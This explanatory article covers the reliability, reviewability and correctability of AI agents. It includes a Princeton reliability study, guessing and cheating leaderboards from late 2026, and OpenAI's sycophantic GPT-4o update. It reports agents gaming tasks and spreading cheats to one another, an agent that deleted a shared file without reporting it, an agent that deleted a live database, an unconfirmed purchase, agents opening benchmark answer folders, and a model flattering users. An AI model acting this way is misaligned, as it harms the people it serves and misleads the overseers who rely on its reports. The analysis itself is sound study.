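# AI product reliability, reviewability and correctability: how they differ from model capability and how they are engineered

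## Capability, reliability, reviewability, explainability and correctability defined

AI product reliability is the extent to which a product built on an AI model performs its intended function consistently and predictably under stated conditions, and does only limited damage when it fails. Engineers distinguish it from *capability*, which is how hard a task the model can do. Developers usually report capability as an average success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known right answers. The distinction matters more in practice as AI *agents* spread. These systems take actions through software tools over many steps instead of only producing text. An agent can edit code or change a database, so its errors have effects outside the conversation.

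The other three properties concern what people can do after a system has produced its work. *Reviewability* is whether someone can use the output and surviving records to check what the system did and whether it was right. *Explainability* is whether someone can accurately state the reasons for a particular output in terms that the person who needs the explanation understands. *Correctability* is whether people can notice a fault, stop it, undo its effects and keep it from recurring, and how much time, money and effort this takes.

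### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop builds an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the shop's refund policy, and pays or declines. The shop tests the agent on 1,000 old requests and it decides 980 correctly, which makes it a capable system by the usual measure.

A refund agent that gets 98% of 1,000 decisions right may still be unreliable. It may refund a customer who writes "cancel my order" but refuse one with an identical order who writes "I want to send this back", or approve a request on Monday and decline the same request on Tuesday. The score also doesn't measure how serious the 20 errors are. They could be refunds that are a dollar short or refunds sent to strangers' bank accounts.

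Now suppose the agent behaves consistently but writes only "refund approved" in the order file. The decision may well be correct, but it is not reviewable, because the shop's accountant cannot tell which order the agent looked up, which version of the policy it applied, or whether the customer had already been refunded.

The shop lacks explainability if it cannot determine why the agent refused a customer's request. This can happen even when the shop has the customer's message, the order data and a record of every step the agent took. If an employee asks the agent why it refused, it will produce a fluent answer, perhaps that the return period had ended, but that answer may have nothing to do with what caused the refusal.

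Finally, the shop discovers in the third week that the agent has been paying refunds on items marked "final sale". The shop cannot switch off the agent without closing its whole help desk, and the money has already left its account. An engineer rewrites the agent's instructions, but the next software update overwrites the fix. The problem is a lack of correctability, since the shop can do very little about the error even though it knows exactly what went wrong. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a milder, real case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information that its chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares.

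### The product layer

Much of what went wrong at the shop was outside the model. The *product layer* consists of the prompts (written instructions that the model receives with each request), default settings, memory, tools, permissions and serving software that sit between a model and its users and shape what users get. For the refund agent, this layer includes the text of the refund policy, the tool that looks up orders and the permission to move money. If the shop changes any of these, its customers have a different product, even though the model is the same.

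*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that reliability should be assessed for the whole deployed system, including the people who oversee it. The paper adapts to AI the methods that engineers already use for other equipment, and it gives an example of a failure in which no component, taken alone, appears to have failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves a repair procedure that a newer one has replaced. The language model presents the old procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and carries out the wrong repair.

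*Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) lists more mundane faults of this kind: database changes that silently break the model's inputs, software that routes requests to the wrong version of a model, and servers that slow down under load. In each case, users can get bad results even though the model works as designed. Vardhan, a specialist in large distributed systems, also argues that most AI failures in production begin outside the model. The article is an opinion piece with no count of incidents, so "most" is an experienced engineer's impression. The weaker claim, that such failures happen and that testing the model alone will miss them, is hard to dispute.

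### What a reliability claim needs

According to Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The claim "the refund agent is reliable" has none of these, so no one can test it yet.

The definition of failure has to cover unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results. Pan and colleagues include policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. An agent that pays the correct refund after reading another customer's messages has therefore failed, although a benchmark that scores only the final amount would count it as a success.

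The *operating envelope* is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions that the claim covers. The shop might limit its claim to requests in English, about orders under $500, while the order database is online. The shop also has to decide whether the envelope includes customers who try to trick the agent into paying, since a system that does well with honest customers may do badly with dishonest ones.

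Evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. With all three elements, the shop could claim, for example, that in 10,000 requests within the envelope during October, the agent paid the wrong amount, paid the wrong person or opened another customer's file no more than 20 times. This claim is better than "reliable" mainly because somebody could show it to be false. The formal definition also includes time. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts an international standard under which a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

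Test results are also valid only for the exact configuration tested. Pan and colleagues call for documenting any change to the model, prompt, policy, tools or workflow and retesting the affected parts. If the shop swaps in a newer model overnight, its October figures are for a product it no longer runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes including these limits in the claim itself, through a profile that would state minimum performance levels, where the evidence came from, how long the claim holds and what voids it.

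The "affected parts" can be hard to identify. A new payment tool plainly calls for new payment tests, but it is much less clear what a reworded sentence in a prompt affects. If a team retests only what it expects to change, it will miss unexpected effects, but it will release very little if it retests everything after every edit.

### Two senses of reviewability, and explainability

"Reviewable" has two meanings. One is how easily a person can check an output. Comparing a $40 refund with a $40 order takes seconds, whereas checking a summary of a long contract may take as long as reading the contract. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by the AI company Anthropic of more than 80,000 people around the world. Their most frequent concern was unreliability, a category that included the burden of verifying answers, hallucinations (confident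 inventions) and inaccuracies.

The other sense is whether the process left adequate records. For an agent, the basic record is a *trace*, the sequence of inputs, tool calls, permissions and effects in one run. But a trace of the software may not be enough, because people also shape decisions. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) extends the idea of adequate records to the whole process, from a system's conception to any later investigation.

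*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets a demanding standard for records of decisions where the right outcome was not obvious. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the outcome, see the limits of what it establishes, work through the decision again or learn why that is impossible, and challenge it. The record must also be true. It need not show that the decision was right, since the shop can fully document a mistaken refund or make a correct one without recording it.

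Keeping records in a set format does not guarantee any of this. Brandes ran a standard format checker on invented records, and it accepted one in which the claim, rule, scope, limits and route for a challenge were all empty. A false record also passed every automatic check. People therefore have to read the records and be able to compare them with what happened.

Explainability differs from both senses of reviewability. NIST uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why. Explainability in the broader sense defined above covers both how and why, while records mainly help show what happened. The accountant can confirm that a refund matched the policy without knowing how the model arrived at it.

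A log of a model's stated reasoning accurately records what the model wrote, but it may be a poor guide to why the model acted. Pan and colleagues point out that a fluent chain of reasoning may be a story made up after the fact, and that a correct answer can follow an invalid argument.

### Correctability and the cost of a fault

Correctability consists of detecting a fault, stopping it, undoing its effects and preventing it from recurring. At the shop, an alarm on unusual payout totals would help detect a fault, and a switch that pauses payments would stop the damage. Undoing it would mean recovering money from some customers and paying others whom the agent wrongly refused. To prevent a recurrence, the shop could add the faulty cases to the tests that every future version must pass. This guards against a *regression*, a change that worsens something that used to work.

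Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having the others. A shop may notice a fault within minutes but have no way to stop the agent, or it may stop the agent immediately but never recover the money.

Engineers who run large online services measure this. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* defines *time to detect* as the time from the start of the impact to the moment an incident becomes visible to an operator. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping such services running.) The average over many incidents is the *mean time to detect*. *Definitions for common SRE terminology*, a glossary from the software vendor Blameless, defines *mean time to repair* as the average time from acknowledging an incident to resolving it. Neither measure includes the time between detection and acknowledgement. If an alarm sounds at 2 a.m. and nobody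 acknowledges it until 8 a.m., those six hours are left out of both, even though the agent is still paying out money.

For estimating damage, then, the whole stretch from first failure to last is what counts:

harm = failures per hour × hours until stopped × average harm per failure

Suppose a bad update causes the refund agent to mishandle 2% of requests. At 200 requests an hour, that is 4 failures an hour, each costing the shop $60 on average. The staff notice after 47 hours and need another 3 to halt the payments, so the harm is 4 × 50 × $60, or $12,000. A model that made half as many of these mistakes would reduce the harm to $6,000. An alarm that caught the original fault within an hour would cut the total time to 4 hours and the harm to $960, without any improvement in the model. Being able to undo payments reduces the harm per failure. If the shop can recover half the money, the average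 falls to $30, leaving aside the cost of recovering it.

The formula is rough, and its main weakness is that it relies on averages. Pan and colleagues, who estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, warn that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If the agent's worst possible error is a single payment of $400,000, last year's average of $60 does not reveal that risk, and stopping the agent an hour later does not help. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, uses simulations to show that average repair times are a poor basis for decisions or for judging whether a team is improving, though they are better for describing what happened.

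### Six practices

Teams build these properties with six main practices. *Evaluation* is testing a system on tasks and conditions that resemble its intended use, preferably with tests designed for that system. This is the aim of the draft NIST framework described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). *Monitoring* is watching a system after release, which NIST considers crucial because AI systems can behave variably and unpredictably. A *guardrail* is a limit on what the system may output or do, enforced by something other than the model's own judgment. For example, payment software might reject any refund above $200. *Human review* is a person checking an output before or after it takes effect. *Record-keeping* is saving traces, approvals and system versions so that somebody can later reconstruct what happened. *Rollback* is returning a system or its data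 to an earlier working state, although restoring an agent's old instructions will not bring back money it has already sent.

### Might capability be enough?

There is a serious argument that this separate effort is temporary. Many of the refund agent's faults seem to come from a lack of intelligence. A better model would treat differently worded requests the same way when they mean the same thing, follow the "final sale" label, flag its uncertainty, keep a clear record without prompting, and perhaps catch and reverse its own mistakes before anyone saw them. In the harm formula, failures per hour multiplies everything else, so the other terms matter less as it approaches zero. NIST suggests human intervention when a system cannot detect or correct its errors, and such cases should become rarer as models improve. The product layer also causes faults, as Vardhan's examples show, so a product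 whose model needed fewer components around it would have fewer parts that could fail.

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from accuracy in 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This is early evidence, and the pattern could change with later models.

Other parts do not depend on how capable the model is. The accountant cannot review even a perfect decision if the shop has kept no record of it, and a more capable model cannot recall a payment that the bank treats as final. Switching to a stronger model also invalidates the old evidence, so the shop would have to test the agent again before it could know that the failures had gone.

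## The Princeton study: measuring agent reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University found that reliability has improved much less than capability. Their study, which appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each task more than once, reworded the tasks, made the agents' tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were, then calculated twelve separate scores from the results.

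### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task each time it tries. Both are 60% accurate, but they would make different products. The refund shop could find out which requests agent A gets wrong and send those to its staff. It could not do this with agent B, because any request might fail on one try and succeed on the next.

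The study captures this difference with a score for *outcome consistency*:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent A therefore scores 1, and agent B scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

Researchers also use two success rates for repeated attempts. The share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts is usually written pass@k, and the share solved in all k attempts is written pass^k. In five attempts, agent B has a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of solving a task at least once and about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of solving it every time.

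| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| True outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 60% | 99% |
| All five runs succeed | 60% | 8% |

Agent B is sometimes the better choice. A programmer with a good set of tests can ask it for five versions of a program and will almost always get one that works, whereas extra attempts by agent A don't help. This approach doesn't suit refunds, because each attempt may pay out money.

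Using only a few runs makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. The Princeton team ran each task five times, and with five runs the estimated score is too high on average by a fifth of the gap between the true score and 1. Agent B's estimated score would average 0.04 + 0.96/5, or about 0.23, and an agent whose every result was a coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0. With 50 runs per task, agent B's average would fall to about 0.06.

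### The twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers have long judged reliability by more than average performance. *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. *Robustness* is whether it copes when conditions change. *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence predicts its success. The study defines *safety* narrowly, as how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results. All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

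| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's list of actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer list |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
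| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, over groups of tasks with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
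| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, over tasks that have one |

The two metrics for actions matter mainly to people who review an agent's work. If the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays in one run, but checks the policy before looking up the order in another, both runs contain the same actions, so the mix of actions scores 1. The sequence scores only 0.33, because turning one three-step list into the other takes two edits. An auditor who has learned to read one sequence has to learn another, even when the refund is right both times.

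Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent is well *calibrated* if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It has good *discrimination* if its confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Random confidence would give a discrimination score of about 0.5. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop decide which refunds to check. An agent with good discrimination and poor calibration would be more useful to the shop, since staff could review the half of its decisions with the lowest confidence.

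The Brier score rewards both qualities, and the study uses it alone to represent predictability in the overall score:

reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) ÷ 3

The consistency score averages outcome, action and resource consistency, with the two action metrics sharing one third of the weight. The robustness score averages its three metrics.

Safety has its own formula:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

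A violation counts as 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if it is medium and 1 if it is high. Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of the overall average because the worst violations are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that scores 0.80 on each of the other dimensions and commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks would have a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. Including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. The study therefore treats safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet, whatever its other scores.

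### How the team ran the tests

The first benchmark, GAIA, consists of questions that take several steps to answer, such as searching the web, opening a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. People get more than 90% of them right. The study used 165 GAIA tasks at three levels of difficulty and counted a response as correct only if it matched the known answer, apart from small differences in format.

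The second, tau-bench, simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's policy and changes a database, for instance by cancelling a flight or issuing a refund. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26. Excluding the faulty tasks mattered most for measuring calibration, because a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

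The team ran every task five times in each condition where they needed repeated results. They set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero for models that allowed it. The runs still varied, because rounding errors and the load on a provider's servers can change a model's output even at that setting.

For the prompt test, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users. One paraphrase was "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". For the environment test, the researchers changed the format of the data but not its meaning. A departure time of 14:00:00 might become 2:00 PM, and the field "flight_number" might become "flightNumber".

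For the fault test, software injected a fault into each tool call with probability 0.2. Timeouts made up 30% of these faults and server errors 25%, and most of the rest were usage-limit errors and lost connections. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the traces for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, skipping an identity check or making an exception because a customer sounded upset.

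### What improved and what did not

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists scores for all 15 agents. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over time, reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. The newest models are all noticeably more accurate than the ones they replaced, but on GAIA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors.

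The improvement in reliability looks small partly because of the scale. The least accurate agent scores 0.69, which is 0.31 short of perfect reliability, and the most accurate scores 0.85, which is 0.15 short, so the shortfall drops by about half. The error rate drops by about three quarters between the same two agents. Reliability therefore still improves less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

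**Consistency** showed the least progress of any dimension in the study. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 on the dashboard. Correcting for the small number of runs would lower these figures to about 0.44 and 0.84, if the runs were independent. The agents were better at choosing the same kinds of action (0.77 to 0.90) than at taking them in the same order (0.58 to 0.78). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, one of the higher scores, because it repeatedly fails the same tasks.

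**Robustness** was high for most models when tools failed or data changed format. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy under the fault test. But the test is milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. According to the published procedure, the software retries a disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105, so only about 2% of calls fail permanently. An agent that makes ten calls per task would have a permanent failure in roughly one task in five.

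Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, with robustness scores from 0.76 to 0.96. The losses were largest on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search. In tau-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few permitted actions. The robustness formula may also understate the problem, because it compares only averages. If an agent fails ten tasks it passed before the rewording and passes ten it had failed, it still scores a perfect 1.

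**Predictability** improved on one measure, calibration. Scores range from 0.36 to 0.93, and recent models, especially Anthropic's, are much better calibrated than early ones. On tau-bench, however, all the agents were badly overconfident, and only newer Claude models showed even modest improvement.

Discrimination ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75. It has generally improved on tau-bench, where most earlier models' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they had got a task right. On GAIA it started higher but has not noticeably improved, and some of the latest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate of the 15 agents solved 80.0% of tasks, but its discrimination score of 0.54 is tied for the lowest. It would have improved its Brier score from 0.81 to 0.84 by stating 80% confidence every time.

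**Safety** compliance clearly improved. Compliance scores range from 0.67 to 0.99, and the most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on tau-bench. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but on the dashboard, 10 of the 15 agents score 0.5 or lower on harm, which means their violations were of medium severity or worse on average.

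### Whether capable models will be reliable anyway

A critic could accept these numbers and still argue that better models will make separate reliability tests unnecessary. A model that solved every task would be consistent by definition, and a confidence of 100% would be accurate for every answer.

The mathematics partly supports this, because an agent that almost always succeeds has little room to be inconsistent. When an agent's average accuracy is a, its true outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, which is agent B's score, and it rises to 0.36 at 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

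The dashboard supports the critic too. Its six most accurate agents are also its six most reliable. Averages of the published scores show where the two groups differ:

| Average score | Six most accurate agents | Other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 42% |
| Calibration | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Compliance | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.67 | 0.62 |
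| Prompt robustness | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Order of actions | 0.72 | 0.69 |

More accurate agents are therefore more reliable on average. Their calibration is far better, but their discrimination, prompt robustness and order of actions are only slightly better. A team that picked its model by accuracy alone would probably get better calibration too, but it could easily get poor discrimination, which the most accurate agent had.

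Rabanser and colleagues reply that the critic is right only when accuracy is perfect, and that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Until then, two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. They add that accuracy is likely to stay well below 100% because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This last point is weaker for people who build products, because a harder benchmark doesn't make the refund shop's work harder. A model might eventually master that work even while it fails elsewhere.

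In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone where errors have serious consequences would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before its reliability stopped mattering. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a month, 99% accuracy leaves 100 errors a month, and nobody knows in advance which requests they will affect. An accuracy of 99.9% still leaves 10 a month. At 99.999% there is about one every ten months, and the shop could probably treat each as an accident.

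The disagreement is then about how soon models will become reliable. Rabanser and colleagues concede that agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years if the trend in their data continued in a straight line. But they expect progress to slow, with the step from 99% to 99.9% about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They have not measured this slowdown, and they say they could be wrong.

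An agent with perfect accuracy can still be unreliable, because accuracy doesn't count broken rules that leave the result unchanged. The study describes an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has given a booking number. Tau-bench grades only the final state of the database, so an agent could reach 100% accuracy on it while skipping that check every time.

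### When consistency is unwelcome

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for ten slogans wants ten different ones, and an agent that can find several routes to a goal may cope better when one is blocked. Training can also require variety, since a model that never tries anything new may not discover a better method. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise teams to drop or reweight any metric that doesn't suit their product. They also recommend requiring more reliability from agents that have more autonomy.

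The separate scores are therefore more useful than the overall one. A shop that only wants correct refunds may not care about the order of the agent's steps, but its auditor may care a lot. An outside reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, similarly criticised the equal weights in the overall score because a bank would worry more about broken rules than about varying costs. The reviewer also pointed out that if two metrics tend to rise and fall together, the average counts the same quality twice.

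### How far the results reach

Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and the study used only 26 tau-bench tasks, so a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. For each benchmark, the study also used only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Teams often improve reliability by changing the scaffold, for example by adding retries or a point at which a person takes over. The scores therefore describe particular combinations of model and scaffold, and the same model could do better or worse in another product.

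The researchers learned how much the scaffold matters when they audited their own. It lacked a component for reading Excel files, so agents had failed every task that included one, however capable the model was. Other flaws could inflate scores. Some agents could open a folder containing the correct answers to GAIA tasks, and in many cases agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version and blocked common answer sites.

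The team also corrected the formula for outcome consistency after four readers reported a mistake. The old version gave a task a score of zero if even one of its five runs differed from the others, so the outcome consistency that Rabanser and colleagues reported in their blog post, 30% to 75%, is well below the current figures. The main conclusion still holds, but a reader who compares the old and new numbers could mistake the correction for an improvement in the models.

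The safety scores depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, an older model than most of those it assessed. The review on PREreview noted that using one AI system to rate the harm done by another requires evidence that the first rates harm well. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, faced the same problem when it used an AI monitor to find cheating by agents. It checked the monitor against cases that people had identified, estimated how many it missed, and presented the resulting rates as minimum figures. Comparing GPT-4o's ratings with those of human judges in a similar way would make the Princeton safety scores easier to trust.

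The team deliberately did not test attacks by people who try to trick an agent. It also chose to leave out uptime and ease of repair, which depend more on the systems around an agent than on its behaviour. A high score in this study therefore doesn't show that anyone could undo the agent's mistakes.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have revealed the weaknesses behind several known failures. In one, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. This is plausible, since a compliance test could include rules against both actions. But the team matched the metrics to the failures afterwards and did not test those products, so nobody knows whether the scores would have looked alarming at the time.

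### Guessing and cheating in late 2026

The dashboard has no results for models released after May 2026. Other organisations have since tested newer models on two related properties: whether a model admits that it doesn't know something, and whether an agent does its task honestly.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer. Its test, AA-Omniscience, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that scoring only correct answers encourages models to guess, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a 50% hallucination rate gives 20 wrong answers, while one that gets 50 right and has a 10%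 rate gives 5.

How much a model knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know can change separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 51% of the questions it could not answer, down from 92% for its predecessor, although its accuracy had risen only modestly.

A low rate alone does not make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On a September 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the very small MiniCPM5-1B guessed least, with a rate of 1%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. The test also uses factual questions, so it does not measure how well an agent would recognise a mistake during a long task.

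Cheating, which researchers often call *reward hacking*, means passing the check on a task without properly doing it. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places.

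One of Faisal's scenarios shows why a success rate can be misleading. An agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check of free space alone would have counted the task as a success.

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate among the 20 models that Gray Swan tested, but that rate does not measure how often the model guesses. The 51% guessing rate is for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on a different kind of task, so the two results cannot be combined to judge either model. A team that needs a model to work honestly and admit uncertainty has to test its chosen model for both behaviors.

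Cheating rates can also change when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated when they saw that the cheat had been accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore poor evidence that cheating will be rare in a product where many agents read each other's work.

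## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025: testing before release and rolling back

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it praised users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as pursuing human approval, for instance by making answers look preferable without making them better. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT advised one user to put $30,000 into a joke business selling excrement on a stick, and praised the clarity of another who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

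OpenAI tested the update before releasing it and later published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, is a short statement. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, describes the training, the tests and the decision to launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

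### How reward signals shape an update

To make an update, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several *reward signals*, and training makes the highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A response can score well on one signal and badly on another, so the weight given to each signal strongly affects what the model learns.

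The April update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not publish the weights, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose a user proposes a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on approval and the primary signal has the rest, then:

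candid answer = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w

flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

When approval has no weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.6. It still scores higher at a weight of 0.2, by 0.72 to 0.66, but at 0.3 the flattering answer leads by 0.69 to 0.68. The primary signal still favours the candid answer by the same margin, but it has less weight in the total.

Testing each change separately isn't enough. In the same example, if one team's change adds 0.2 to the weight on approval and another's adds 0.1, the candid answer still scores highest after either change alone, but not after both. OpenAI tests many small adjustments independently before combining them. Its early assessment was that the changes in this update, which also involved memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic.

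That explanation is plausible but tentative. OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for the first time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that it seemed not to have done so before. But OpenAI's first statement had described such feedback as a normal part of teaching its models, so the April signal may have added to an existing practice.

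### What each release check could detect

After training, the combined model went through four kinds of check.

The offline evaluations measured mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so methods for testing it were already known.

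The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking dangerous instructions, along with high-stakes questions about topics like suicide and health. Someone who asks for an honest opinion of a business plan and gets flattery is not malicious, and the question may not look dangerous. OpenAI also tested for hallucinations and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress over time. For models at the frontier of capability, it added tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks, as well as *red teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but these were also aimed at problems other than flattery.

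The third check was an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users still on the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage patterns. Several candidate versions reached this stage after scoring well on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

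This A/B test had a serious weakness because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to judge the result. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, the training will encourage it and the test will count it as an improvement. The test could show whether users liked the new version, but it couldn't independently check whether their approval was a good measure of quality.

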